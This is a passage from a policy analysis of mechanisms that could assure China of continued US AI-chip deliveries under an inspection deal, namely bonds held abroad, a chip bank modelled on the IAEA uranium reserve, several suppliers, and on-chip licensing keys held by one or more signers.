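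For many years, Iran replenished the account that paid American claimants their awards from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. The Jewish Press (2016), citing the State Department, reports that the tribunal's process resolved about 4,700 private American claims within 20 years and paid out more than $2.5 billion. But on November 5, 1992, after some large awards, the balance fell to $253.6 million, and Iran did not restore it. Iran argued that only two private claims remained, worth at most $62 million before interest, and that the account had paid every award so far. In December 2000, after the account had been short for eight years, the tribunal ruled that Iran had to replenish it promptly whenever it fell below $500 million.

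The money already in the account worked as intended, but the promise to add more failed. Washington should therefore pay a chip bond in full before China's first disclosure. The bond could shrink as deliveries accumulate, because China has the most to lose early on.

### Who would hold the money, and who would provide it?

China would not accept an American custodian for a bond, because it might wait decades to get its money back. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran paid $400 million for American military equipment that it never received. According to PBS, the United States returned the money in January 2016, 37 years after the revolution, with $1.3 billion in interest.

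A foreign branch of an American bank would be no safer, because part of the money in the 1981 escrow came from Iranian deposits that Washington had frozen in such branches. Banks elsewhere usually clear dollar payments through New York, where American authorities can block them. European custodians may not look neutral to Beijing either, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022, most of it in Belgium. Gold in a Persian Gulf central bank's vault would be harder for Washington to reach. American officials could still threaten that country's banks, but they would have to confront a friendly government to recover the gold.

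Washington would also have to fund the bond, possibly from the 25 percent tariff on H200s bound for China. At about $37,500 a chip, sales of 100,000 chips a year would bring in roughly $940 million. Congress could direct that revenue into the bond until it was fully funded. Chinese buyers would in effect pay for much of their own insurance, but Washington would still lose money it could otherwise have kept. The tariff comes in only as chips are delivered, so the first year's bond would need money from somewhere else.

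### A bank for chips

A third country could hold chips instead of cash. The nearest precedent is the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, which holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years. A member state can buy from the reserve when exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it cannot get fuel any other way. The state must also have opened all its nuclear material to inspection, so India, which keeps its weapons sites closed to inspectors, would not qualify.

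Donors gave the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank $150 million, which the agency expects to cover at least 20 years of operation. NTI contributed $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, and describes the bank as the first of its kind that no single country controls. It began operating in December 2019, and the host plant has had no requests since, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The lack of requests is weak evidence about whether the reserve discourages politically motivated cutoffs, because commercial suppliers have been reliable enough that few countries would have needed it anyway.

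A chip bank would release its stock to China if Washington stopped supplying without a confirmed breach. It would give a cheating buyer nothing, like the bond and unlike a buffer inside China. A year's supply of 100,000 chips at $37,500 each would cost $3.75 billion, 25 times what donors gave for the uranium bank. If prices followed relative performance, the stock would also lose more than $1 billion in value in the first year. The bank could limit the loss by selling its oldest chips to China and replacing them, but it would have to buy the replacements from the supplier whose cutoff it guards against.

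US export rules are the larger obstacle, because they would still cover the stored chips. A warehouse in Kazakhstan would need BIS permission to send H200s on to China, and BIS could revoke that permission in the same week it stopped direct sales. If the warehouse shipped anyway, BIS could put it on the Entity List.

The uranium bank depends less on any one government because its stock doesn't have to come from the United States. According to the IAEA, Kazakhstan's state company supplied the second shipment, which a Russian plant had enriched. Chip buyers have much less choice of supplier. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used in frontier AI accelerators and that no other company can match its scale or yield.

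The stockpile could be inside China, with a neutral body controlling the lock and the Chinese buyer already named on the export license. Releasing the chips would then involve no further export. BIS could still claim that the release needed its approval, but it could not stop the chips at a border. China could break the lock, but that would end all later deliveries. This seems more workable than a warehouse abroad, as long as Beijing let the chips in, which it has mostly declined to do with the H200s in Hong Kong.

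### Would more suppliers help?

Besides its own reserve of nuclear fuel, the IAEA lists a Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, a British guarantee of enrichment services and an American reserve. A country that falls out with one of these governments can turn to another.

China can buy accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, but both need licenses from BIS, so a change of policy in Washington would stop both at once. Having two American suppliers does help if one of them stops selling while Washington still permits the sale. When Nvidia stopped shipping its Hopper chips, AMD could in principle have filled some of the gap. To protect itself against a change of policy, China would need a supplier that doesn't depend on American technology, which at present mostly means Huawei.

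### Chips that stop without a fresh code

Designers have proposed chips that need regular permission to keep working. Such chips could extend Washington's power to hardware already installed or limit that power, depending on who can grant the permission.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a digital key unlocks a set amount of computing on a chip. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new key.

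*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design in which thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control some essential operation. Each circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authorizer. The authorizer signs the number with a secret key, and once the circuit has checked the signature, the chip may perform a fixed number of operations. An old permission can't be reused, because the next random number will be different. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

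If Washington alone held the key, it could stop installed chips by declining to sign. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as an advantage, a "pause button" that works after deployment. It would strengthen deterrence. If losing the installed chips raised a cheating buyer's loss from 10 to 16, the required difference in cutoff risk would fall from 40 percentage points to 25. But China would face the same loss if Washington cut it off for some other reason. In the earlier example, China could tolerate a yearly cutoff risk of up to 25 percent because its chips and buildings would still be worth 4 afterward. If the chips became useless, that limit would fall back toward one in six.

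Aarne and Petrie suggest reversing this effect by having chips accept a permission signed by any one of several major states, so that nobody could disable a chip unless all of them refused. The same approach would work with a neutral inspectorate.

| Whose signature the chip needs | Who can stop the chip | Honest buyer | Cheating buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's | Washington | Can lose installed chips at any time | Loses installed chips |
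| Both Washington's and the inspectorate's | Either of them | Can lose them through either one's decision | Loses installed chips |
| Either Washington's or the inspectorate's | Only both together | Keeps them while the inspectorate signs | Loses them after a confirmed breach, if Washington also refuses |
| Any one of Washington's, the inspectorate's or China's | Nobody, since China would always sign | Keeps them | Keeps them |

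The third arrangement is conditional revocation built into the hardware, in which the chips stop working only if both Washington and the inspectorate refuse to sign a new permission. Suppose that in any year Washington has a 25 percent chance of refusing for reasons of its own, and the inspectorate has a 5 percent chance of refusing by mistake. If these are independent, an honest buyer has a 1.25 percent risk of losing its installed chips each year and a 95 percent chance of keeping them for four years. Each permission should last longer than an inquiry takes. If the inspectorate has 60 days to rule on a suspected breach, a 90-day permission would keep the chips running until it had decided.

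Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips could always allow some basic computing, such as running finished models that the authorities had once approved. A dispute could then stop a company from training its next large model without shutting down the services its customers already use.

### How close are shared keys to working?

The proposals rely on hardware that still needs development. Of the eight plans for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include offline licensing through firmware and four include kill switches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, classes built-in off-switches as needing research and development. It rates a related scheme, in which several governments must all approve a training run, as speculative, and notes that nobody has built a prototype. It also cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which these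 permissions rely on, would take leading chipmakers 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A deal limited to newly made chips would not have to wait for metering to become widespread.

A firmware update could bring a simpler version to chips that already exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges this very unlikely to withstand a government that wants to defeat it, although security cameras and other ways to detect tampering might help. China would have the chips and the engineers to try. Petrie mainly aims to stop a well-funded private group and treats a state with physical possession of the chips as the harder case.

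China would worry about what else the chips contained. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia answered that its products had no backdoors or kill switches. Chinese companies that saw a declared switch might suspect a hidden one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the security parts together, or that each could supply one of two processors whose outputs must match. Either approach would take time and much cooperation between rivals.

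According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the text of the congressional bill states that it does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's performance. The checks that Avellar and Grunewald think are feasible within about a year would not let anyone turn a chip off either.

### What Washington could still defeat

The arrangements that best survive a cutoff are those that need no further action from the US government. Gold already in a foreign vault, chips already running in Shenzhen and a key the manufacturer has permanently wired into a circuit all stay in place when the policy changes. An export license for a warehouse abroad, a top-up for a bond and next quarter's delivery all need a US official to act after the government has decided to cut off access.

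| Device | Cost to Washington of a cutoff | How Washington could defeat the device | Does it help a cheating buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly exchange | Later inspections | Stop the next delivery | A little, up to a quarter's chips |
| Early delivery | Almost nothing extra | Withhold spare parts and updates | Yes |
| Bond held abroad | The bond | Block payments in dollars, or threaten the custodian's banks | No |
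| Chip bank abroad | The stored chips | Refuse permission to send them on, or blacklist the warehouse | No |
| Several suppliers | Sales lost to others | Apply the foreign direct product rule | Yes, if others keep selling |
| Either-signature keys | Control over installed chips | Threaten the inspectorate, or sell new chips without the second key | No |

The bond, the chip bank and the shared keys all depend on a neutral body, and the United States can put pressure on such bodies. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, which cut them off from American banks and companies. It could do the same to inspectors who kept signing authorizations for Chinese chips, or who ordered a custodian to pay out the bond. Spreading the work among inspectors from several countries, with a backup key in each, would make this harder, because Washington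 would have to sanction officials from friendly governments to shut down a data center whose owner had followed the rules.

Washington would also have to pay the bond and approve the chip design before the deal began. It would be asked to do so when it most wanted inspections, and the money would already be abroad if a later president wanted to stop the chips. In a crisis, the gain from stopping deliveries could still exceed the loss. With a bond of 4 and a discount factor of 0.4, Washington would continue yearly deliveries if its gain from a cutoff were 10 but stop them if the gain were 11.
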